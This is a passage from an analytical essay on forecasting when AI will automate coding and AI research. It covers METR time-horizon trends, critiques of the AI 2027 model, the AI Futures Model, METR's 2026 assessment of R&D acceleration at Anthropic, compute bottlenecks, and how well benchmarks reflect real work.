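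In the group's December 2025 model, the shape of the curve could move the date by years. With Kokotajlo's settings and superexponential growth, the forecast date for the Automated Coder was 2029. Changing only the growth to exponential moved it to 2034. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One version of the model extended the 80% time horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave about 40% of its weight to a superexponential curve on which each doubling took 10% less time. titotal worked out the equation for this curve:

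H = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, α is the fraction by which each doubling shortens, and t is the time since the start. The exponent is negative, so the horizon H goes to infinity as the expression in brackets falls to zero, which happens at t = T₀/α. In the worked example, that is 131/0.1 = 1,310 days, or 3.6 years.

On the superexponential curve, neither the starting horizon nor the threshold affects the date when the horizon becomes infinite, which titotal found hard to accept. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 seconds instead of 12 hours, the year-long horizon would arrive 4.2 years later with a constant doubling time of 131 days, but only 1.2 years later on the superexponential curve.

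The *AI 2027* team replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, not simply as time passes. A 12-second horizon is 11.8 doublings behind a 12-hour one. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling time at 12 seconds should have been about 455 days. This answers the objection about starting points well, but it doesn't settle the choice of α, the percentage by which each doubling time shrinks. The original model fixed α at 10% with no allowance for uncertainty. In the worked example, values of 5% and 15% put the year-long horizon 2.3 and 1.7 years away, but an infinite horizon 7.2 and 2.4 years away. The choice therefore matters most to forecasters with very high thresholds. Lifland later added a range of values for α.

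titotal also ran the model backward and found that its superexponential curve badly missed METR's past measurements. The team traced most of the mismatch to a bug. In Lifland's version, AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had meant to interpolate the extra speed, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a speedup of 1.87 at the halfway point. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06, so it had AI accelerating research much too early. With the bug fixed, the superexponential curve matched the past much better and the exponential one matched it worse. The team admitted that the good match was partly luck, since they had not tested this before publishing.

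Fixing the bug made Lifland's median about nine months later. That fix and other corrections, most of them from titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. titotal also found that the chart on the scenario's website, on which each doubling is 15% easier, did not come from the model. Lifland agreed that it did not represent the model's results.

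Fixing bugs doesn't answer titotal's broader objection that many different curves fit METR's data. titotal fitted two curves with three parameters each to the 11 data points then available, and they matched about equally well. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible story behind it, put the arrival of a superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

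The team agreed that many curves fit the data, but defended the model as better than intuition alone. They also said that they should have given superexponential growth more weight, partly because of the argument about infinite horizons and partly because of the skills that long tasks require. They argued that very short tasks draw on many separate pieces of knowledge, while long tasks depend mostly on planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can do these things over a month may need to learn little more to do them over a year. titotal expected the opposite for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. Settling this would require measuring AIs on tasks that take a month or more, which METR is only beginning to reach.

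### Has the trend started to flatten?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a slowdown just as well. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Growth on such a curve speeds up until an inflection point and then slows toward a ceiling. METR had tried this kind of curve and put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues put it at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper came out.

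Different ways of measuring error can produce this kind of disagreement. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a twofold error counts the same for GPT-2's two seconds as for GPT-5's two hours. Ge and colleagues minimized errors in the horizon itself, so GPT-2 hardly counts and the few newest models determine the curve's shape. Their S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the two fits minimized different errors.

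Later measurements are incompatible with this S-curve. A curve of this type levels off at twice the height of its inflection point. The record-setting models on either side of June 2025 included o3, with a horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, and GPT-5, with 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling must be about three to five hours. METR's newer tasks raised its estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55%, and the same adjustment would raise the ceiling to seven hours at most. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, although the low end of its confidence interval is below seven. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and by November the best models had horizons of about a working week.

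Ge and colleagues also proposed a model to explain the flattening. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the abilities of the base language model and one for reasoning, the skill of working through a problem step by step before answering. Companies began training models specifically for reasoning in September 2024, with OpenAI's o1-preview. In the fitted model, base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning took over as the source of growth until its own inflection point in June 2026. The product of several S-curves can look exponential until the last one levels off. The fitted model stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026 and then plateaus.

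The plateau had not appeared by November. METR's seven-month trend, extended from GPT-5, reaches about seven hours in July 2026. An S-curve is at half its final height at the inflection point, so further gains in reasoning could at most double this, to about 14 hours. The measured horizon of a working week is nearly three times as long. Ge and colleagues allowed for a new breakthrough that would restart growth, and they presented their model as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast. But almost any continued growth could count as such a breakthrough, which makes the general hypothesis hard to test.

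A later fit on the blog *AGI Progress Journal* shows how unstable these ceilings are. An S-curve fitted to 13 record-setting models leveled off at about 17 days, and an exponential curve fit the data about equally well. The estimated ceiling had risen from hours to weeks because new models had passed the old ceiling. Growth may well flatten eventually, but data from before then provide very little evidence of the level at which it will.

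### What if computing power grows more slowly?

A better reason to expect a slowdown is that AI companies may be unable to keep expanding their computing power at the current rate. *METR Time Horizons* cites Whitfill and colleagues, who found that compute and time horizons have both grown three- to fourfold a year. It predicts that growth in compute will slow after 2030, when keeping up the pace would cost trillions of dollars.

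Suppose that horizons depend only on compute, and that every doubling takes twice as long from the start of 2028. If horizons double every 131 days until then, they complete 5.3 of the 7.4 doublings needed to reach a year, and the slowdown moves the year-long horizon from October 2028 to mid-2029. If they double every 196 days, they complete only 3.5, and the date moves from January 2030 to February 2032. A slowdown therefore delays late forecasts more than early ones. This is why some people at AI companies have described their timelines as having two peaks. They expect AI either to reach the milestone during the current build-up or to need many more years of gradual improvements in chips and algorithms.

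Recent progress suggests horizons do not depend on compute alone. If horizons double every 3.5 months for two years, they end up about ten times as long as if they had doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons* points out that companies got this extra growth without increasing their compute costs any faster than before. If they can find other methods as productive as reinforcement learning, slower compute growth will matter less than the calculation above implies.

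The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of compute when it compared its December 2025 model with the one behind *AI 2027*. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributed about one year of the delay to slower projected growth in the leading company's compute and workforce, and another year to including the compute that researchers need for experiments, which the old model ignored. It attributed about two years to smaller speedups from AI before the milestone, and the rest to updated estimates, mostly of how horizons grow.

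### The AI Futures Model, stage by stage

The December 2025 model combines these influences in a simulation of a leading AI company. The AI Futures Project runs it many times with different settings to get a probability distribution. Data support only some of the settings, and the rest are the forecasters' guesses.

The simulation begins with the automation of coding. The forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and the model uses the METR trend to convert it into a required amount of effective compute. The model then calculates when the company will reach that amount. Effective compute grows when the company trains on more hardware and when its researchers find better algorithms. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments, and becomes harder as the easy ideas run out. AI assistance adds labor but not compute for experiments, which limits its benefit.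 Cotra (2026) gives a simple version of this relationship in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, researchers have to work about four times as fast to make algorithms improve twice as fast.

Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for this stage. He moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data could slow progress. His earlier model had given December 2028 for the superhuman coder, while his own forecast was 2030. In hindsight, he thought 2030 looked more accurate.

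The next part of the simulation covers research taste and ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher. The model defines taste as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. To estimate how quickly AI will go from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's, the group looked at how quickly AI has moved through the human range on other measures. This stage is short if AI already has good taste when coding becomes automated, and longer if a lack of compute for experiments slows the company.

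Once AI does all the research, better AI researchers produce still better ones. What happens next depends on whether AI systems' improving taste, which lets them get more out of each experiment, outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The AI Futures Project summarizes the outcome in a number, b, which is the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous doubling took, counting only improvements in taste.

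Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If b is 0.7, roughly the value in the *AI 2027* model, five doublings take about 17 months, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches some limit. If b is 1.2, the median in the new model, five doublings take 45 months, and each takes longer than the last. The value of b varied widely across simulations, falling below 1 in 38% of them and below 0.7 in 17%. Growing compute and better coding also make takeoff faster than it would be based on b alone. With Lifland's settings, superintelligence followed the Automated Coder within a year in 26% of simulations and within three years in 43%.

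Kokotajlo trusted this last part of the model less than the part that dates the Automated Coder. He thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular setting, and he expected little new evidence within a year. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues updated the model to account for the fact that a company has to train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms. This lowered the chance the model gave to a very fast takeoff.

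### Extrapolating uplift or revenue instead

By August 2026 the group regarded time horizons as a weak basis for predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, because forecasters disagreed so much about the threshold and the shape of the curve. It added two other ways to estimate the effective compute required. The method it prefers uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of a company's software engineers.

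Lifland and colleagues also offer a simple version that uses only three numbers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the extra speed, which is uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift was 2, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

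The threshold matters much less here than with time horizons. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32 for the uplift of an Automated Coder, and using that number instead of 20 adds only three and a half months.

Current uplift is harder to measure. A METR study found speedups of 1.04 to 1.2, while staff in an Anthropic survey from April 2026 reported a geometric mean of 4. With a five-month doubling time, starting from 1.04 gives an Automated Coder in the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027. METR thought its own figures were too low. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task takes.

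The doubling time comes partly from the same kind of survey. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the extra speed doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually strong for its release date, lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant exaggeration would have little effect on the doubling time. Kokotajlo settled on five months partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower. In November 2026 Cotra inferred from a METR investigation that AI might already be speeding up research labor at Anthropic about tenfold. If coding uplift were the same, it would need just over one more doubling to reach 20.

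The other new method uses the revenue of AI companies. The simplest version extends revenue until it equals most of the world economy. In its December 2025 post, the AI Futures Project started from annual revenue of about $20 billion for the leading companies, assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold a year, and reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group cautioned that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually leveled off, and that it is unclear how much revenue would correspond to a given level of AI capability. Still, revenue has the advantage of measuring what customers pay for instead of performance on a test. It has also grown quickly. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project.

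Lifland and colleagues were surprised that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, and called the agreement somewhat encouraging. It is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because each method only sets the effective compute that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then converts that amount into a date. The same forecasters also choose the thresholds. Even with all three methods available, the three forecasters' August 2026 medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030.

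## Is AI speeding up its own development, and what does that do to the dates?

A fitted curve predicts well only while the causes of past growth continue. For most of the past decade, AI improved because companies bought more computing power and human researchers found better methods. If AI now does a growing share of the research, the second cause is changing, and a curve fitted to the old data will predict too late a date for reaching a given level of capability.

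Suppose a milestone is two years away at the old pace of progress. If the pace has doubled and stays there, the milestone arrives in 12 months. If the pace also keeps doubling every year, because better AI keeps making research faster, it arrives in about nine months. For a milestone six years away at the old pace, the same two assumptions give 36 months and about 19 months. This feedback therefore matters most for distant milestones such as superintelligence, while the dates of near ones depend mainly on how fast progress is now.

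In November 2026, METR published an estimate of the current pace at one company, Anthropic. Within a week, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try the models.

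Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, puts the new trend at 29 points a year. That implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year, close to the long-run rate on Epoch AI's public index.

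Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. The interval also depends on one assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these choices fit the data about equally well. Equal steps on the index may not be equal gains in ability, so a steeper line does not necessarily mean faster improvement.

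The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own series may be the better guide. Anthropic's relatively slow stretch before late 2025 somewhat supports the first explanation.

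### A one-time jump or a faster trend?

Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump in early 2026, when the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview appeared, and progress at the old rate otherwise. Such a jump would bring every later date forward by the same amount, whereas a steeper trend would bring distant dates forward by more than near ones.

The unreleased models are evidence against a one-time jump as the whole explanation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times the old pace to 1.9 times. When dprkay redrew METR's chart without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models, a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one fit the data quite well. With that fit, a milestone two years away at the old pace is now about 15 months away, compared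 with 13 months at METR's 1.9. The difference is small because the trend gets steeper in both fits. The fits differ more in what they imply about the cause, since a jump could come from a larger model instead of from faster research.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It also thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

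Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. At this point, AI was mainly helping people do research. It could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

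Readers can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. For example, the company withheld estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, saying they could help other developers speed up. The public version also omits METR's reasons for the 80% figure. The redacted material might not settle the matter, since METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations.

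One reason to trust METR's judgment is its independence. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report for the Associated Press that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although companies give it free use of their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. The evaluators also don't seem to have been looking for the result they found. Mowshowitz notes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

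Anthropic's estimates were similar. In a public report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. A private version had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress: it must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it might imminently meet this threshold. Based on METR's figures, Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold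 by mid-July, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labor

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who took no part in METR's assessment, estimated how much more in three steps.

The first step is to separate software from hardware. Effective compute is the product of training compute and algorithmic gains, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Suppose training compute supplied a third of past growth and algorithms supplied two-thirds. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to supply five-thirds of the old total for the overall growth rate to double, which is 2.5 times their past contribution. If training compute supplied half of past growth, algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3 and widens it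 to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

The second step separates labor from experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas relationship, a standard formula in economics:

speed of algorithmic progress = labor^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

If the two inputs matter equally, a is one half. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast by adding only labor then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor, the square of the speedup.

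The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work. Before AI helped much, companies kept up by hiring and by buying more compute. Anthropic can't hire fast enough to sustain the new pace, so the contribution from AI has to keep growing to hold progress at twice its old speed. Cotra estimates that after several months the speedup has to have grown to roughly tenfold, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions.

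Cotra compares tenfold labor to giving every researcher ten days of working time for each calendar day. This differs from having ten times as many employees, who would get in each other's way.

The table shows how the result of the first two steps changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Labor speedup needed |
|---|---|
| Cotra's figures: overall progress doubles, a = 0.5 | 4 to 9 times |
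| AI makes overall progress only 1.4 times as fast | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| Labor matters slightly more than compute, a = 0.55 | 3.5 to 7.4 times |
| Labor matters much less than compute, a = 0.3 | 10 to 39 times |
| Experiment compute also doubles relative to its old trend | 2 to 4.5 times |

The estimate depends most on the role of compute. If compute is a severe bottleneck, AI must already be speeding up researchers enormously to have had this much effect, but further speedups will also help less. If Anthropic has been giving its researchers much more compute for experiments, the implied speedup could be as low as twofold. The third step increases each of these figures, but would add little if the acceleration from AI is very recent.

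Cotra's tenfold estimate is close to the average from informal emoji polls on Slack in October, in which Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty people have judging their own speedup. Even if staff do finish their own tasks 12 times as fast, AI development may speed up by less, because they still have to wait for training runs.

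Developers' reluctance to work without AI has made it hard to run the experiments that would normally settle how much AI speeds people up. METR's first trial found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by about 20% in early 2025. A second trial tested newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes its results as unreliable. That trial had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who took part.

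### The AI Futures Project's new extrapolations

Lifland and colleagues published their update on November 10, five days after METR's assessment. They took METR's estimates to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the historical rate, or about 80% of a doubling on a log scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They estimated that this put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

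They then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in several ways.

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line, until AI has the research taste of a SAR | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
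| Uplift per index point | The growing effect of each capability index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop in software that leads to superintelligence in about a year | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match the observed acceleration | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one calculation allows for uncertainty in the model's settings. The two dates for uplift per index point differ because they make different assumptions about when AI started to help. If the employees' reports are accurate, automation has built up gradually and the method gives December 2027. If there was no meaningful automation a year earlier, AI produced the whole speedup in twelve months, so the trend is steeper and the date moves to July. Davidson's model assumes that software improvements can keep accelerating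 without more hardware, which is disputed.

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, and including it would make their dates earlier. The labor method gives the latest date, even though employees' reports may be exaggerated. The group also thought that method's assumption of exponential growth might be too cautious.

The dates are fairly close together, but the methods share much of their evidence. Most depend on recent data from Anthropic, and several on METR's estimate. A rough calculation shows how much that estimate matters. September 2027 is ten months after the update, which amounts to 20 months of progress at the old pace if progress is now twice as fast. The same progress would take until January 2028 at 1.4 times the old pace, and until July 2028 at the old pace.

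Even July 2028 is earlier than Kokotajlo's previous forecast, which gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. The update therefore reflects a higher estimate of how good AI already is at research, as well as a faster trend. The group inferred AI's current research ability partly from the acceleration, so if METR's estimate is too high, AI is probably further from a SAR than the calculation assumes, and the dates would be later still.

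### How filtering works, and why a surprise counts against the model

The last row of the table reuses the August 2026 version of the AI Futures Model, which Lifland and colleagues had anchored to coding uplift. They kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026. The median SAR date in those simulations was February 2027.

This is earlier than the straight-line extrapolation for two reasons. The simulations include the further acceleration from automation. They also tend to have AI systems that were already good at research in September 2026, typically with the research taste of a median human researcher. Otherwise, AI could not have sped up progress so much by November.

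The group tried adding a second filter, keeping only simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2 in May 2026, and the dates became later. In simulations that pass the November filter alone, the speedup usually grows even more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months, so the May filter removes many of the fastest ones.

Filtering is a standard way to update a forecast, and it works well when the model had assigned the observation a reasonably high probability. Before METR's report, however, a speedup of 1.7 or more by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The simulations that remain after filtering are unusual ones with extreme settings, and their later course depends on parts of the model that nobody has tested under such conditions.

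A surprise this large is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model. Such a speedup had at most a 4% chance if the model was right, and the forecaster thought it had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's confidence in the model should fall to about 35%. The filtered date of February 2027 is correct only if the model's structure is sound, so it also becomes much less credible.

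The mistake doesn't necessarily make the forecast too early, because a model that underestimated acceleration once may do so again. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in the model's settings and structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

The model may instead have been right, and METR's estimate too high. Filtering treats 1.7 as known. Suppose five times as many simulations had a speedup near 1.3 as near 1.7. Then 1.7 would be the more likely value only if METR's evidence favored it over 1.3 by more than five to one. Most of that evidence is redacted, so outsiders can't judge whether it does. The group's members did not adopt the filtered result as their own forecast, though they too expect a SAR in 2027.

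### Will a shortage of compute for experiments limit the feedback?

AI can multiply a company's research labor without adding chips. Many economists expect the lack of additional chips to limit acceleration, because faster researchers will have to wait for their experiments to run. In the strictest version of the argument, progress can be only as fast as the scarcer input allows, so speeding up labor alone achieves almost nothing.

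In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers this strict version refuted. Davidson argues that progress has roughly doubled because of more labor, while compute has grown no faster than before. A milder bottleneck that starts to matter later remains plausible, and Davidson always thought that kind was more likely.

Current data can hardly distinguish a mild bottleneck from no bottleneck. The table below compares Cotra's Cobb–Douglas formula with one in which labor is a poorer substitute for compute. Both formulas give labor and experiment compute equal weight and assume compute stays on its old trend.

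| Labor speedup | Algorithmic progress, Cobb–Douglas | Algorithmic progress, poorer substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.3 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 4 times |

(The second formula has an elasticity of substitution of two-thirds. With an elasticity of 1, it becomes Cobb–Douglas.)

With a tenfold labor speedup, both formulas give an acceleration near the range of 2 to 3 that Cotra inferred from METR's report. With a hundredfold speedup, one formula gives three times as much acceleration as the other. AI could therefore double a company's pace of progress and the company could still be close to a ceiling.

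Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, inferred from Anthropic's code output that AI plausibly makes the company's researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and every project needs fixed proportions of coding and other work. If coding then became instantaneous, they could complete twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. A larger increase in code means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it has little value, as it would if a team tested many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

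Davidson's argument also assumes that labor is the only input that sped up. Tadepalli (2026) questions this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half if Anthropic increased experiment compute in proportion to labor.

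Greenblatt's version of the Cobb–Douglas formula, which Tadepalli uses, gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and experiment compute 0.45. If both inputs grow fourfold, algorithms improve four times as fast. If only labor grows fourfold, they improve 2.1 times as fast, and if only compute does, 1.9 times. Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on this formula.

If that is right, the evidence against bottlenecks is weaker than Davidson thinks, because nobody has seen what happens when labor speeds up and compute does not. The acceleration would also be harder to sustain. A company can double its experiment compute by moving chips from other uses, but once it has no more chips to move, its experiment compute can grow only as fast as its total supply.

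Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic had reason to do rather than on figures for what it did. Even if the argument is correct, AI assistance made the additional compute worth having, so more capable AI would keep creating demand for it. The feedback would still exist, but its speed would depend on how quickly the company could get chips. Tadepalli concludes that regulators who want to slow AI research should restrict the compute used for it.

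Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR reported no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is relevant evidence because METR saw the internal data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it, and a bottleneck that appears only at much higher speeds might not be visible yet.

### Will ideas run out faster than AI can find them?

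Even with plenty of compute, feedback leads to ever faster progress only if each improvement in AI generates enough research to produce a larger one. Davidson divides this feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI provides more research labor, more labor increases total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. Progress accelerates on its own if the combined effect of these stages outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

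METR's report led Davidson to revise each stage by a different amount. A moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in research labor, so the first stage looks much stronger. The second looks somewhat stronger, subject to the doubts about compute, and the third only a little stronger. Some recent gains, such as those from reinforcement learning, came easily, which suggests that a given amount of effort produces more progress than Davidson had thought. But the more of the acceleration AI caused by adding labor, the less reason there is to think ideas have become easier to find.

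By this reasoning, a skeptic who accepts that progress has sped up but doubts that AI is responsible has to conclude that progress got easier for some other reason. That would strengthen the third stage, and AI-driven research would benefit from it later.

The growth of training compute may also limit software progress, because some of the best algorithms might work only in very large models. Researchers could not discover or benefit from those algorithms without larger training runs, however fast they worked. Davidson takes METR's failure to find bottlenecks as evidence against this limit, but not proof.

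Davidson became much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. Davidson is less convinced of an explosion than the AI Futures Project is, but expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress never accelerates further, and thinks society could not handle even that pace.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points to a limit outside AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a SAR to an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything as one more research problem, so faster research shortens it. People with later timelines often reply that this step requires data from other fields, which AI companies may not be able to collect faster by automating their own research. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and studied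 the automation of AI research, so its findings don't bear on this objection. People who hold it can accept a SAR in 2027 and still expect the later milestones to take many years.

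## Do benchmark trends describe real work?

METR's time horizons, its assessment of Anthropic and the ECI mostly measure progress on tasks with a clear goal and a checkable result. Much research is not like that. If AI does worse on research that isn't, a forecaster who reads "one working week" off METR's chart will overestimate what AI can do in a real job today. The forecaster's dates may also be too early. How much too early depends on whether AI is improving as fast at real work as on benchmarks.

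### Why are benchmark tasks so tidy?

Each time METR tests a model, the model makes about 1,000 attempts at tasks, so METR needs software to score them. That excludes tasks whose success depends on a colleague's opinion or stays unknown for months. METR also writes complete instructions so that the AI and the human contractor start with the same information, whereas an employee often starts with a vague request and has to work out what the boss wants. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work.

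AI agents did worse on the messier tasks in METR's 2025 study. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when it judged each piece of work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. A code change can pass every test and still duplicate existing code or lack documentation. In March 2026, METR reported that many of the changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted into the real project.

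Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in math and coding, where software can check the answer. Newsroom America reports that the method is harder to apply when nobody can define success clearly or check it quickly, as with the choice of what to research next. So AI companies can improve their models fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark. Benchmarks could therefore overstate both how good AI is at real work and how quickly it is getting better.

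### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how AI performs at a company's own work. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains that an AI agent classifies the outcomes of tasks researchers gave to coding agents, and that OpenAI groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. OpenAI leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removes some of the messiest work, so even these figures may overstate the agents' performance.

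OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a November follow-up, used an updated method. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

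METR's formula converts these rates into rough time horizons if each band is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The 50% horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The 80% horizon is about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, but these figures are less certain because they are much shorter than the shortest tasks in the table.

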